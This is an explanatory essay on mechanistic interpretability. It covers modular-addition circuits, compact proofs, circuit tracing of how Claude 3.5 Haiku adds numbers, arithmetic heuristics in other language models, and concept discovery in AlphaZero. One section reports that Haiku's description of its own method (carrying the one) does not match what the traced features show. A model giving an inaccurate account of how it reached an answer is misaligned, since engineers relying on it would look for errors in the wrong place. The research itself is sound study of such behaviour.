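Each neuron has its own angle, φ. It responds strongly when the midpoint is in one direction, more weakly as the midpoint moves away from it, and not at all on the far side of the circle. Its effect on the scores is a wave shifted by 2φ, almost exactly double its own angle. The neurons' angles are spread fairly evenly round the circle, so adding up their effects is like estimating the area under a curve by filling it with thin rectangles. With infinitely many neurons, the estimate would be exact:

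∫ max(0, cos(s + φ)) · cos(t + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(2s − t), for φ from −π to π.

Here s is the direction of the midpoint and t is the angle of a possible answer. The neurons and the weights after them can carry out every operation on the left side, and the angle s is doubled on the right. In the network that Yip and colleagues examined most closely, the rectangles came within 3% to 5% of the true area. The same pattern appeared in most of the 150 additional networks they trained.

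The final scores of Yip and colleagues' pizza network fit the clock's formula better than the pizza's, so a researcher who had studied only the scores would probably have concluded that the network was a clock. Yip and colleagues traced the better fit to a second, smaller wave in most neurons, at twice the main frequency. This wave adds to the right answer's score when a and b are nearly opposite, which makes up for the pizza's weakness.

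### Shorter proofs

People can feel that they understand a network when they do not. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues suggest an objective test. If people understand how a network works, they should be able to prove that it works without trying every input.

Gross and colleagues studied small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and then copy whatever they attend to. The researchers wrote 102 kinds of proof that the networks were accurate, and compared the proofs' length with the accuracy they guaranteed.

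| What the proof uses | Calculations needed | Accuracy guaranteed |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the network's workings; it tries all 16.8 million inputs | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The network's division into three separate pathways | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| The account of how attention picks out the largest number | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The first proof gives a perfect guarantee but doesn't explain how the network works. The others are far shorter because an explanation lets the prover deal with many inputs at once. For example, if the network hardly attends to small numbers, the prover doesn't need to check every combination of them. But the guarantees are weaker because the explanations are only approximately true. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that fitted the explanation more closely.

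A short proof is not enough to show that people understand a result. Wolfram's proof has only 307 steps, but nobody can say why its result is true. The test is more useful for revealing what an explanation leaves out. Yip and colleagues applied it to their pizza network and could prove only that the rectangles' area was within 48% to 70% of the true area, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. They attribute the gap to not fully understanding how the errors from neighbouring rectangles cancel out.

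Gross and colleagues met a similar problem, which may be the best evidence in this work for the pessimists. After they had explained everything they could, small numbers with no apparent pattern remained in the weights. These did little harm in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst way they might combine, and this soon makes the guarantee worthless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors do not build up from layer to layer. If so, people might be able to explain how a large network gets its answers without being able to prove that it will keep getting them right.

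### When several explanations fit

Even a very small network may have more than one explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks on simple logical functions and kept them small enough to list every candidate explanation. They found that different parts of one network could each reproduce its behaviour, and that the same part could have several interpretations. Several algorithms could also match a network's internal causes and effects. This makes it doubtful that Nanda and colleagues can claim to have found *the* algorithm.

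Part of the answer is to require explanations to be faithful. In Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense, an explanation is faithful only to the extent that the values it gives for each layer match the network's activations there. This requirement rules out the programmer's method of adding and then subtracting 113, and it can distinguish the clock algorithm from the pizza algorithm, since only the pizza algorithm depends on midpoints.

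But more than one explanation can probably meet this requirement. Méloux and colleagues were already comparing algorithms with the insides of their networks, and several still passed. People also have some freedom to choose which activations correspond to which step of an explanation, much as Searle could choose which molecules in his wall counted as symbols.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, extended the work on modular addition to a wider family of mathematical operations. Another team later studied the same task and arrived at a different mechanism. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025), both explanations of the same model seemed valid, yet they contradicted each other. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that each network has a single ideal explanation, but finding it can be hard. They recommend choosing between rival explanations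 much as scientists choose between theories, by asking which is simpler, which predicts new observations and which is harder to adjust after the fact. They consider compact proofs promising because such proofs take account of several of these qualities together.

How much rival explanations matter depends on how they differ. If two explanations imply different effects from changing an activation, an experiment can show that at least one is wrong. If they imply the same effects for every possible change, they are like the *and* and *or* descriptions of a single circuit, and either one would let a person predict the network's mistakes. Méloux and colleagues' result is therefore a better argument against talking about "the" algorithm than against people being able to understand the network. The serious danger is that an explanation passes every test so far but fails on an input nobody has tried.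 Researchers can test all 12,769 questions about addition modulo 113, but they cannot test every input to a language model.

### From one task to large systems

Some small gaps remain, but it would be hard to argue that this network's algorithm is beyond human understanding. People needed computers to find the explanation, but a person can keep it in her head. The case also weakens the argument that training will produce incomprehensible procedures because it selects only for results. Apart from its pressure towards small weights, training selected only for results here, and it produced a method that people could describe with familiar trigonometry. Hardly anyone would think of using sines and cosines to add 100 and 50, but people can understand how the method works.

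The task suited this kind of analysis, though, because the researchers knew what the network was supposed to compute, and waves are a natural way to describe numbers that go round in a circle. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) says that an exact analysis would be harder for other kinds of modular arithmetic, because some of them have no neat formula. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports the same kind of waves in networks that add more than two numbers, but says that a full theoretical understanding of how transformers do modular addition is still a challenge.

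Some researchers hope to apply what they learn from small networks to the most advanced systems. They could do so if the "universality hypothesis" is true. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) describes this as the hypothesis that similar features and mechanisms recur across different tasks and models. The work on modular addition only partly supports it. Circles appeared in many networks, so it makes sense to look for them in the next one. But changing the attention was enough to replace one algorithm with another, and few of the deeper networks passed the test for circles.

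The amount of work is also discouraging. Nanda and colleagues say that their analysis took a lot of manual effort, and that larger models contain more mechanisms and use them for harder tasks. Almost two years passed between their paper and Yip and colleagues' explanation of what the neurons do in a similar network. AlexNet has more than 250 times as many weights. Better tools might speed up the work, but explaining one network does not show that every network can be explained. Whether every network can be is partly a question for mathematical proof.

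The network also performed only one task, addition, so every important part of it was involved in adding. A language model such as Claude can add too, but it uses the same weights to translate letters and write poems, so anyone who wants to explain its arithmetic first has to find out which parts of the model do the addition.

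## How Claude adds two numbers and how it says it does

In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which makes Claude, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight model from October 2024, adds 36 and 59 (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). They also asked the model how it had reached its answer, and its description did not match what they had found inside it. According to *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of the research, the strategies that such models learn "arrive inscrutable to us, the model's developers".

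### A more readable copy

Haiku's neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers think this happens because a model has more concepts to represent than neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. To get around this, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a "replacement model" to do the work of Haiku's neurons with different parts, called features. It has 30 million features, but it was trained to use few at once, so only about 235 are active on average for each token. People can often say what a feature responds to, such as numbers that end in 6.

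The replacement model only approximates Haiku. To study one prompt, the researchers add an error term wherever the features don't fully reproduce Haiku's real activations, and they copy Haiku's attention on that prompt without trying to explain it. The corrected model gives exactly the same output as Haiku, but nobody can interpret the error terms.

An attribution graph is a diagram of how the features in this corrected copy affect one another and the answer. Each arrow has a strength:

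strength of the arrow from s to t = activation of s × weight from s to t

Adding up everything that feeds into t gives its total input, as with an ordinary neuron. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes the features and arrows that have little influence on the answer. Hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows often remain. The researchers then manually group features that do similar jobs.

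Because the graph describes the copy, the researchers have to test it on Haiku itself. They change a group of features, for example by reversing the sign of their activations, and check whether later features and the answer change as the graph predicts. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before measuring these effects, which makes it harder to fit the explanation to the results. The tests are still coarse, because the researchers usually changed several features at once and reported the result for whichever layers gave the largest effect.

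### Two paths to 95

Addition is unusually easy to study this way because there are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. The researchers could run them all and see which ones activated each feature. For 36 + 59, the graph contains two main paths, one for the rough size of the answer and one for its last digit.

| Stage | Size of the sum | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| One of the numbers | add something near 57 | add something ending in 9 |
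| Both numbers | something near 36 plus something near 60 | something ending in 6 plus something ending in 9 |
| The sum | near 92 | ends in 5 |

The size path is imprecise at every stage, so 59 counts as both "near 57" and "near 60". This does no harm, because the numbers that end in 5 are ten apart. Of 85, 95 and 105, only 95 is close to 92. Features on both paths raise the scores of the answers that fit them, and 95 gets support from both. (The full graph is less tidy and also contains a path of medium precision.)

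The middle row of the table shows an intermediate step, which Haiku needs because a single feature cannot directly detect that a sum is, for example, 5. The input that determines whether a feature activates is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, or f(a) + g(b). To detect a sum of 5, the feature would have to be active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, so f(1) + g(4) and f(2) + g(3) would both be above zero. The same four contributions make up f(1) + g(3) and f(2) + g(4), so at least one of those would also be above zero, and the feature would wrongly respond to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. For the intermediate step, Haiku uses features that work like entries in a table of one-digit sums, such as "6 and 9 give 5".

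When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", Haiku answered 98. Only the last digit changed, as expected from the graph. The researchers could predict which part of the answer would change, but not reliably what it would change to. Adding 9 to 9 would explain the 8, but then suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, since 6 + 6 = 12, and Haiku answered 91.

The feature for 6 and 9 is also active in text that doesn't look like a sum, such as a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the volume's year, 1995, which comes next in the citation. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for 9 and 9, Haiku predicted 1998 instead. The feature for 6 and 9 was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where a period that started at minute 6 was likely to last about 39 minutes. Lindsey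 and colleagues do not know how Haiku recognises that a citation or a table calls for addition.

If the path that estimates the size of the sum were off by more than 5, Haiku should still get the last digit right but miss the answer by exactly ten. A pupil who forgets to carry the one makes the same mistake with 36 + 59, and gets 85. But Haiku might also make it with 42 + 53, where the pupil would not because there is nothing to carry. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) argues that interpretability researchers should make more use of such patterns of error, because different algorithms fail in different ways.

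### Carrying the one

The researchers asked Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it had got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced how Haiku had produced the 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before.

The reply is partly right, since Haiku does rely on having memorised that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The rest describes the method that schools teach, in which the tens digit depends on whether the ones column produces a carry. But Haiku estimates the size of the whole sum, so its estimate already includes any carry. Suppressing the last-digit features left that estimate mostly intact.

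Haiku's reply therefore correctly explains how to add 36 and 59, but it doesn't faithfully describe how Haiku added them. An engineer who relied on it to find out why Haiku sometimes adds wrongly would look for a mistake in carrying, which is the wrong place to look.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because Haiku learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. A language model learns largely by predicting the next token of existing text. Training on a text that contains "36 + 59 = 95" adjusts the weights to make 95 more probable, by whatever calculation achieves that. Training on a teacher's explanation of the same sum makes "carry the 1" more probable. The loss does not compare the explanation with the activations that produced the answer. The training text contains many descriptions of the school method, because people use it and write about it, but it could not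 have described Haiku's own method, which nobody had yet discovered.

A language model may still be able to describe its own workings. Attention lets the model draw on its activations at earlier tokens while it writes later ones, so some information about how it reached 95 may still be available when it writes its explanation, but training did little to make it use that information. The exchange is also a single example from a small model, which answered before anyone asked how it got there. A model that writes out its working first can use what it has written, so judging such chains of thought requires separate evidence.

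### A bag of heuristics

Other researchers have looked inside different language models and described their arithmetic in ways that seem to disagree. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two sizes of Llama 3. They concluded that these models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of simple rules that each make the right answer slightly more likely, rather than following a general algorithm or memorising whole sums.

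One neuron in the smaller Llama model, for example, is active for subtractions whose answer lies between 150 and 180. Given 226 − 68, it raises the scores of numbers in that range, including the right answer, 158. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the answer leaves a certain remainder after division. Nikankin and colleagues found that about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough for the model to do arithmetic correctly. They matched 91% of these neurons to a rule that people can recognise. Their standard was loose, however, because it only required an overlap of more than 60% between the problems that activated a neuron most and those the rule picked out.

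They then switched off all the neurons for one rule at a time. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, a larger drop than on other problems. The models usually still answered correctly because several other rules supported the same answer.

Nikankin and colleagues found that the problems the model got wrong had more relevant neurons, on average, than those it got right, but the neurons gave the correct answer less support in total. A shortage of rules therefore does not explain the mistakes, and a list of the rules is not enough to predict them. A person would also need to know how strongly each rule acts, and some rules fail to activate on problems where they should.

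### A clock with several hands

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something much more like an algorithm. They found that GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B represent each number as a point on several circles and a straight line, which they call a helix. On the circle with period 10, each increase of one is a tenth of a turn, so 6, 16 and 36 have the same position. The other circles have periods of 2, 5 and 100. The models add two numbers by adding their angles, as does the small network that learned to add modulo 113.

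For 36 + 59, the positions in fractions of a turn are:

| Period | 36 | 59 | Sum, ignoring full turns | What this tells the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | the answer is odd |
| 5 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | it is a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 | it ends in 5 |
| 100 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.95 | its last two digits are 95 |

The other circles are useful alongside the one with period 100 because the points on that circle are almost as close together as those in the small network. The points on the circle with period 10 are 36° apart, which makes the last digit much easier to read.

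To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number and then replaced its activations for that number. Inserting the complete activations for the right number raised the right answer's score by 8.34. Inserting only the part the helix captures raised it by 7.21, about 86% as much. The helix worked less well on some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5, so it is probably not the only way the model represents numbers.

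Kantamneni and Tegmark also traced the calculation through GPT-J's 28 layers. Attention copies the two helices to the end of the problem, mostly in layers 9 to 14. Neurons in layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for the sum, and later layers turn that into an answer. The researchers suspect that the neurons combine the two helices using the same trigonometric identities as the small network, but they could not isolate that step.

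### Do the findings conflict?

Both teams studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, so the disagreement cannot simply be due to different models. Much of it comes from describing the same things at different levels. Suppose a neuron is active whenever the sum ends in 5. Nikankin and colleagues would say it follows a rule about the answer's last digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark would say it responds to one part of the circle with period 10. Both descriptions make the same predictions about when the neuron is active.

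Haiku's two paths fit this interpretation. The last-digit path has the same function as the circle with period 10, and the size path resembles an imprecise reading of the line and the largest circle. Ameisen and colleagues saw similarities with both accounts but also found features that do not fit a pattern of waves, such as one for sums that start with 9. They call Haiku's method a "graph of heuristics" because simple rules about the inputs feed into more precise rules about the answer.

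The teams still disagree about whether the parts form an algorithm. Kantamneni and Tegmark believe they do, but they could not isolate the step where the addition happens, which would settle the question. They also allow that the clock may be one of several methods in the same model, particularly in Llama3.1-8B, where the helix for the sum had less influence on the answer. Nikankin and colleagues have better evidence about individual neurons and tested all four basic operations, but they looked only for rules that people had already thought of. Those rules might seem unrelated to someone who had not found the circles behind them.

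*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports some progress on the missing step. It identifies 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that use waves to compute the sum of two numbers. The model uses these neurons both for ordinary addition and for reasoning about things that repeat in cycles. However, the researchers had to alter the waves very strongly to change the model's answers, which suggests that later layers also affect the result.

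How a model splits numbers into tokens can affect how it adds more than its size does. Llama 3 treats every number up to 999 as one token, whereas Gemma-2-9B treats each digit as a separate token and so has to combine the digits. According to *Convergent Evolution* (2026), models trained only on addition reliably develop circular representations when the answer takes several tokens, because each token is then a sum modulo 1,000. When the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the representation a model develops depends partly on chance.

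Some models may do something like carrying. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) describes how researchers trained small programs to read digits and carries from the activations of models writing out a sum digit by digit. The researchers inferred that a model had lost a carry when a digit was one too low, and that it had carried when it should not have when a digit was one too high. This assumes that the model adds each pair of digits correctly. Finding a carry in the activations also does not prove that the model uses it. Still, Haiku's description of carrying the one may be more accurate for a model that writes out a long sum than it was for Haiku.

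### How much of a large model has anyone explained?

Addition is one of the best cases. Lindsey and colleagues chose the examples they published because their method had worked on them. They say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even in those cases they discovered only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The replacement model is one source of error. Its features reproduced the output of Haiku's neurons with a normalised error of 21.7%, averaged across layers, compared with 11.5% for a smaller, 18-layer test model. When Ameisen and colleagues ran the smaller model's replacement without correcting its errors, it chose the same next token as the original on only half of a set of fairly difficult prompts. Small errors in one layer grow as later layers build on them.

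The error terms can also hide the whole mechanism. When asked in scrambled spelling for malicious software, Haiku refused. Almost everything the graph showed for the scrambled words was unexplained error, so the researchers could not find out how Haiku had recognised the request.

The graph also doesn't explain why Haiku attends to particular words. When a story about Aunt Sally breaks off after a later "Aunt", Haiku predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to this prediction, but not why Haiku attended to that word. If Haiku answers a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph shows that it chose option B because it had marked B as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the year the war ended.

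Even when a graph is successful, researchers must choose between a complete account and one that a person can understand. Ameisen and colleagues compared graphs of different sizes for one prompt about an acronym. Their completeness score measures roughly how much of the input to a graph's most important parts the graph accounts for.

| Parts kept in the graph | Completeness score |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
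| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

A person could probably learn the 27-part diagram, but it leaves out a good deal and covers only one token of one answer. An account of a whole ability is much larger. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features played a prominent role in adding two-digit numbers.

Lindsey and colleagues call complexity their most consistent finding, and write that Haiku's mechanisms can "apparently only be faithfully described using an overwhelmingly large causal graph". This is better evidence for the pessimists than the low success rate, which might only reflect one method in 2025. If no shorter account exists, no unaided person could understand Haiku as a whole. But the addition study also shows that a short account of thousands of parts is possible. The two paths to 95 fit into a small table that explains a great deal, though not why one experiment gave 91.

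People also misread features. Before the researchers checked all 10,000 sums, they thought the "6 plus 9" feature meant "the sum ends in 5". Features about refusing requests can't be checked this completely, so similar mistakes would be much harder to notice.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long review of the field, lists other problems with the features: some are never active, some duplicate one another, and some change when researchers repeat the training from a different random start. It also lists incompleteness and the difficulty of working with larger models as open problems, and false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding as a risk.

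One possible remedy is to train networks that are easier to read. Barez and colleagues review several such methods. In weight-sparse training, for instance, most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections for a researcher to follow. Researchers might learn from such a network how a language model could do a task, but they would still have to check whether an ordinary model like Haiku does it the same way.

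### Complete understanding or useful understanding

Researchers disagree about what to aim for. Barez and colleagues distinguish an "ambitious" approach, which seeks a complete account of a model's mechanisms, from a "pragmatic" one, which starts from particular safety problems and tests methods on measurable stand-ins for them.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, describe the ambitious goal of turning a network's weights into algorithms and pseudocode that people can read. They think this depends on the universality hypothesis, since otherwise researchers would have to start again with every model. Circles appear in several language models trained by different organisations, but the role of chance in single-token addition is a reason not to rely on the hypothesis, even for a task this simple.

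Williams and colleagues give a philosophical reason to doubt that complete understanding is a clear goal. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules, and which level matters depends on what they want to know. The same may be true of language models, although many researchers look for the one correct way to divide a network into parts. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with the word "during", and found no feature that was active for all of them. Someone looking for the true parts of the model would see this as a failure, but someone who wants to stop Haiku from writing "during" can group the features that lead to the word.

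This argument seems right about explanations of particular behaviour. An engineer who wants to know why Haiku got a sum wrong needs to understand the features for addition but can ignore those for rhyme. The argument is weaker when someone wants to show that a model has no dangerous behaviour, because the danger may lie in a part that nobody thought to examine. Lindsey and colleagues accept that their methods are not ready for this. They think there is a significant chance that the graphs would miss the calculation that mattered, so finding nothing wrong would be only very modest evidence that a model was safe.

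## Chess machines and concepts that people may lack

Chess endgame tables cover every position with only a few pieces left and give the result of perfect play from each one. A schoolchild could learn how a program fills in such a table, but some of the winning moves in it seem to baffle even grandmasters. With language models, by contrast, researchers who cannot explain an answer usually attribute the difficulty to the model's algorithm, which nobody has read in full.

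### Working backwards from checkmate

The program works backwards from checkmate and records the status of every position, as ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* describes. It lists every arrangement of the chosen pieces and marks those in which Black is already in checkmate. Then it applies two rules again and again:

- White wins if it is White's turn and at least one move leads to a position that Black has lost.
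- Black loses if it is Black's turn, Black has a legal move, and every legal move leads to a position that White wins.

It finds Black's wins in the same way. When the rules can't mark any more positions, every unmarked position is a draw. The four positions below, in which White has a king and queen against a lone king, show the program working backward one step at a time.

| White king | White queen | Black king | Turn | Result |
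|---|---|---|---|---|
| c6 | d7 | d8 | Black | Checkmate |
| c6 | h7 | d8 | White | White mates at once by moving the queen to d7 |
| c6 | h7 | c8 | Black | Black can go only to b8 or d8, and White mates next move either way |
| c5 | h7 | c8 | White | White wins in two moves, starting with the king to c6 |

The algorithm is globally intelligible, because a student who understands the rules can say why any entry in the finished table is right and predict where the table might be wrong. For example, the programs assume that neither player can still castle (a special move with the king and a rook), so an entry may not hold for a position in which one of them can.

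Its product is a lookup table, like the book in Levesque's Summation Room, but small enough to exist. The tables for seven pieces, counting the two kings, cover about 424 trillion positions. Bojun Guo generated the complete set in five months, according to Lichess' *7 piece syzygy tablebases are complete*.

### A win in 517 moves

In 2006 Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval announced a position in which a queen and knight need 517 moves to overcome a rook, bishop and knight. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) explains that this count stops when White reaches a clearly won position, such as after a decisive capture. A later table contains a forced checkmate in 549 moves, but White spends the first six turning a pawn into a knight to reach the same kind of ending. (Nobody could win like this in a tournament, where a player can claim a draw after fifty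 moves without a capture or a pawn move.)

The chess writer Tim Krabbé played through an earlier record, a mate in 262 moves, and wrote that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess the day before. He thought he could never understand at least 1,000 of the 1,097 moves that the two sides make in the 549-move win. Guy Haworth of the University of Reading, who published that record, was more hopeful that people might one day explain such lines using chess principles.

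Krabbé was giving his own judgement, not reporting a test of grandmasters. Some of the difficulty may also come from asking for the fastest win, since a slower one might be easier to follow. But people can understand some long endings. Two knights can need as many as 115 moves to beat a pawn, but the tables confirmed much of what the analysts Troitsky and Chéron had worked out about that ending.

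Suppose a player asks why White retreats a knight on move 200. A true answer, based on the table, is that every other move wins more slowly or not at all. She could check this by following every branch to the end, but the answer would not help her choose a move in a similar position. She wants a reason such as "the knight has to guard this square until the king arrives". The two rules cover only legal moves and their results, so a program can apply them perfectly without containing anything that corresponds to such a reason.

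A baffling answer is therefore poor evidence that people cannot understand the algorithm behind it. The table also gives people excellent reason to trust a move they cannot explain. Hankins's worry about sudden failure does not apply here, because people understand why the rules work.

### Looking for new ideas in AlphaZero

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search procedure uses these estimates to explore possible continuations. People designed the search, but training set the weights that determine how the network judges a position.

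The network learned some concepts that people already use. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from its activations, although its training did not reward it for resembling people. However, this method can find only concepts that researchers already know to look for.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They defined a concept as a unit of knowledge that someone can pass on to help another person or machine with a task. They assumed each concept corresponds to a vector, a list of numbers used to score the network's activations.

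To find such vectors, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with lower-rated ones it had considered. Suppose the network had only three activations, with values 4, 1 and 7 in the preferred continuation and 4, 6 and 2 at the same point in a worse one. The vector (0, 0, 1) counts only the last activation, so it scores the continuations 7 and 2. The vector (1, 0, 0) scores both 4, so it does not distinguish them. A real vector had to score the preferred continuation higher at every step, and for one of the layers they studied it had 16,384 entries. Among the vectors that worked, they chose the one whose entries had the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to leave most entries at zero. They reversed the comparison for plans that prevent something from happening.

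Many of these vectors might apply to only one position or represent something that every good player knows. Schut and colleagues therefore used two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the finished version's move in positions that exemplified the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on the rest. This improved it more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games did. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

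The second filter removed concepts that human games could represent as well as AlphaZero's games could. Schut and colleagues ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from grandmasters' games through the network. They extracted basic patterns from each set of activations, then tried to rebuild each concept's vector by combining patterns from one set at a time. A concept passed only if AlphaZero's patterns gave the closer match no matter how many patterns they allowed in the combination. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

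A concept could pass the second filter even if a player had already thought of it. Both sets of patterns came from AlphaZero's network, which may represent its own style of play better than it represents people's. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the elements of one concept they describe in detail were already known separately, and that the surprise was in how AlphaZero combined them.

### Teaching four grandmasters

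Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for those puzzles and solved new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before teaching | Correct after teaching |
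|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

The results are encouraging, but the study was very small. Each grandmaster studied a different set of concepts, and with four puzzles per concept, one extra correct answer counts as an improvement. Schut and colleagues randomly assigned puzzles to be solved before or after the teaching, so the later ones may have been easier by chance. They call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would require a larger one.

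The main article also describes no comparison group of grandmasters who took both tests without seeing AlphaZero's answers. Schut and colleagues had made a similar comparison for the earlier version of AlphaZero by training it on random positions. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much of the grandmasters' improvement came from the particular concepts and how much from learning to expect strange moves. Schut and colleagues accept that expecting strange moves could explain part of the improvement, though they think this less likely with players who routinely look for unusual ideas.

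One puzzle illustrates what a grandmaster could learn. The grandmaster chose the natural move, developing a bishop to a useful central square. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, where Black could drive it back with a pawn, and then retreated it to the natural square. This leaves Black's pawn on h6, which weakens Black's king. In one continuation, White later gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, a bad trade by the usual piece values. White is better in that line only because the pawn is on h6, and would otherwise be losing.

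After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster wrote that the detour was clever because it provoked the pawn's advance. This comment explains the plan, because it identifies what the plan depends on. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for this concept before the teaching, and two of the four new ones afterwards.

Choosing the right move doesn't always show understanding. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the study's preprint, describes a grandmaster who found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle but missed a queen move that was part of the plan. After the teaching, the same player got a new puzzle on that concept wrong. The scores can also understate players' understanding, because players often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then chose another.

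A grandmaster who reliably picks AlphaZero's moves in new positions can predict AlphaZero but may not be able to explain it. Even Schut and colleagues struggle to say what the concepts are, describing one as roughly "dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which would give a player little help in choosing a move. In a stricter test, players would alter a position so that AlphaZero's plan no longer works, for instance by putting the pawn back on h7. Schut and colleagues suggest something similar, in which players would try their own moves against AlphaZero and see how it replies. Even a player who fully grasped the concept would not know how the network's weights detect it.

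### Alien concepts

Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer a way to describe the concepts that people might still lack after all such teaching. Some of a machine's concepts are ones that people already have. Others are new to people, who could learn them with effort, a good explanation or an effective translation. The machine's remaining concepts, which people could not learn in these ways, are alien concepts if the machine relies on them.

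By this definition, the endgame tables contain no alien concepts, however strange the moves look, because the program that makes them relies only on checkmate, legal moves and the two rules, all of which people understand. AlphaZero's network is a better place to look for them, because its learned activations might represent something that no player has thought of.

Evidence that a concept is alien would have to show both that the machine uses it and that people cannot learn it. For the first part, Ayonrinde and Jaburi give three conditions, adapted from Jacqueline Harding, for saying that activations represent something. To represent the weakness of Black's king, for example, the activations must carry information about it. AlphaZero must play worse if researchers remove that information. Researchers must also be able to make AlphaZero treat a safe king as a weak one by inserting the information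 where it doesn't belong.

Researchers could not label positions for a concept they lack, as they can for a familiar one such as a weak king, but they could still remove a vector from the activations and see whether AlphaZero plays worse. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* reports a related experiment with themes that people had already labelled. Strengthening a theme's vector improved AlphaZero's answers to puzzles on that theme, especially for vectors that had also detected the theme accurately in other positions. The main evidence that the new concepts were useful was that they helped a weaker version of AlphaZero.

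The study could not have shown that people are unable to learn a concept. Schut and colleagues kept only concepts that one network could teach another by example, so before a grandmaster saw any concepts, they would have discarded those that could not be taught this way. A player's failure to improve on a concept is weak evidence that people can't learn it, because the players had only a few hours with four examples. Schut and colleagues think that more time might lead to deeper insights.

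### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture that people can understand such machines, and they give the conjecture a strong and a weak form. In the strong form, humans can understand everything important for an intelligence's behaviour, as long as the intelligence contains implicit explanations and belongs to a certain "explanatory complexity class". In the weak form, humans can understand most of its important behaviour. Under the strong form, people may take as much time as they need and use concise explanations, memory devices and other tools. If it is true, no machine in the class is beyond the understanding of a whole community, though many may be beyond that of an unaided person.

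The conjecture is based on an analogy with computing. A general-purpose computer can simulate any other, given enough time and memory, so perhaps a mind that can explain things well enough can understand any other mind of the same class. But Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave it to later work to define the classes and prove that such universality exists. Until someone does, the strong form is hard to refute, because its defenders could always say that a machine people can't understand belongs to a different class.

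They argue that mechanistic interpretability depends on at least the weak form, and that a convincing case against that form should lead researchers to reconsider their work. That seems right for anyone who wants a complete account of a model. An engineer with a narrower aim could still find out that a network relies on the water in photographs of boats, even if people could not understand half of its other concepts.

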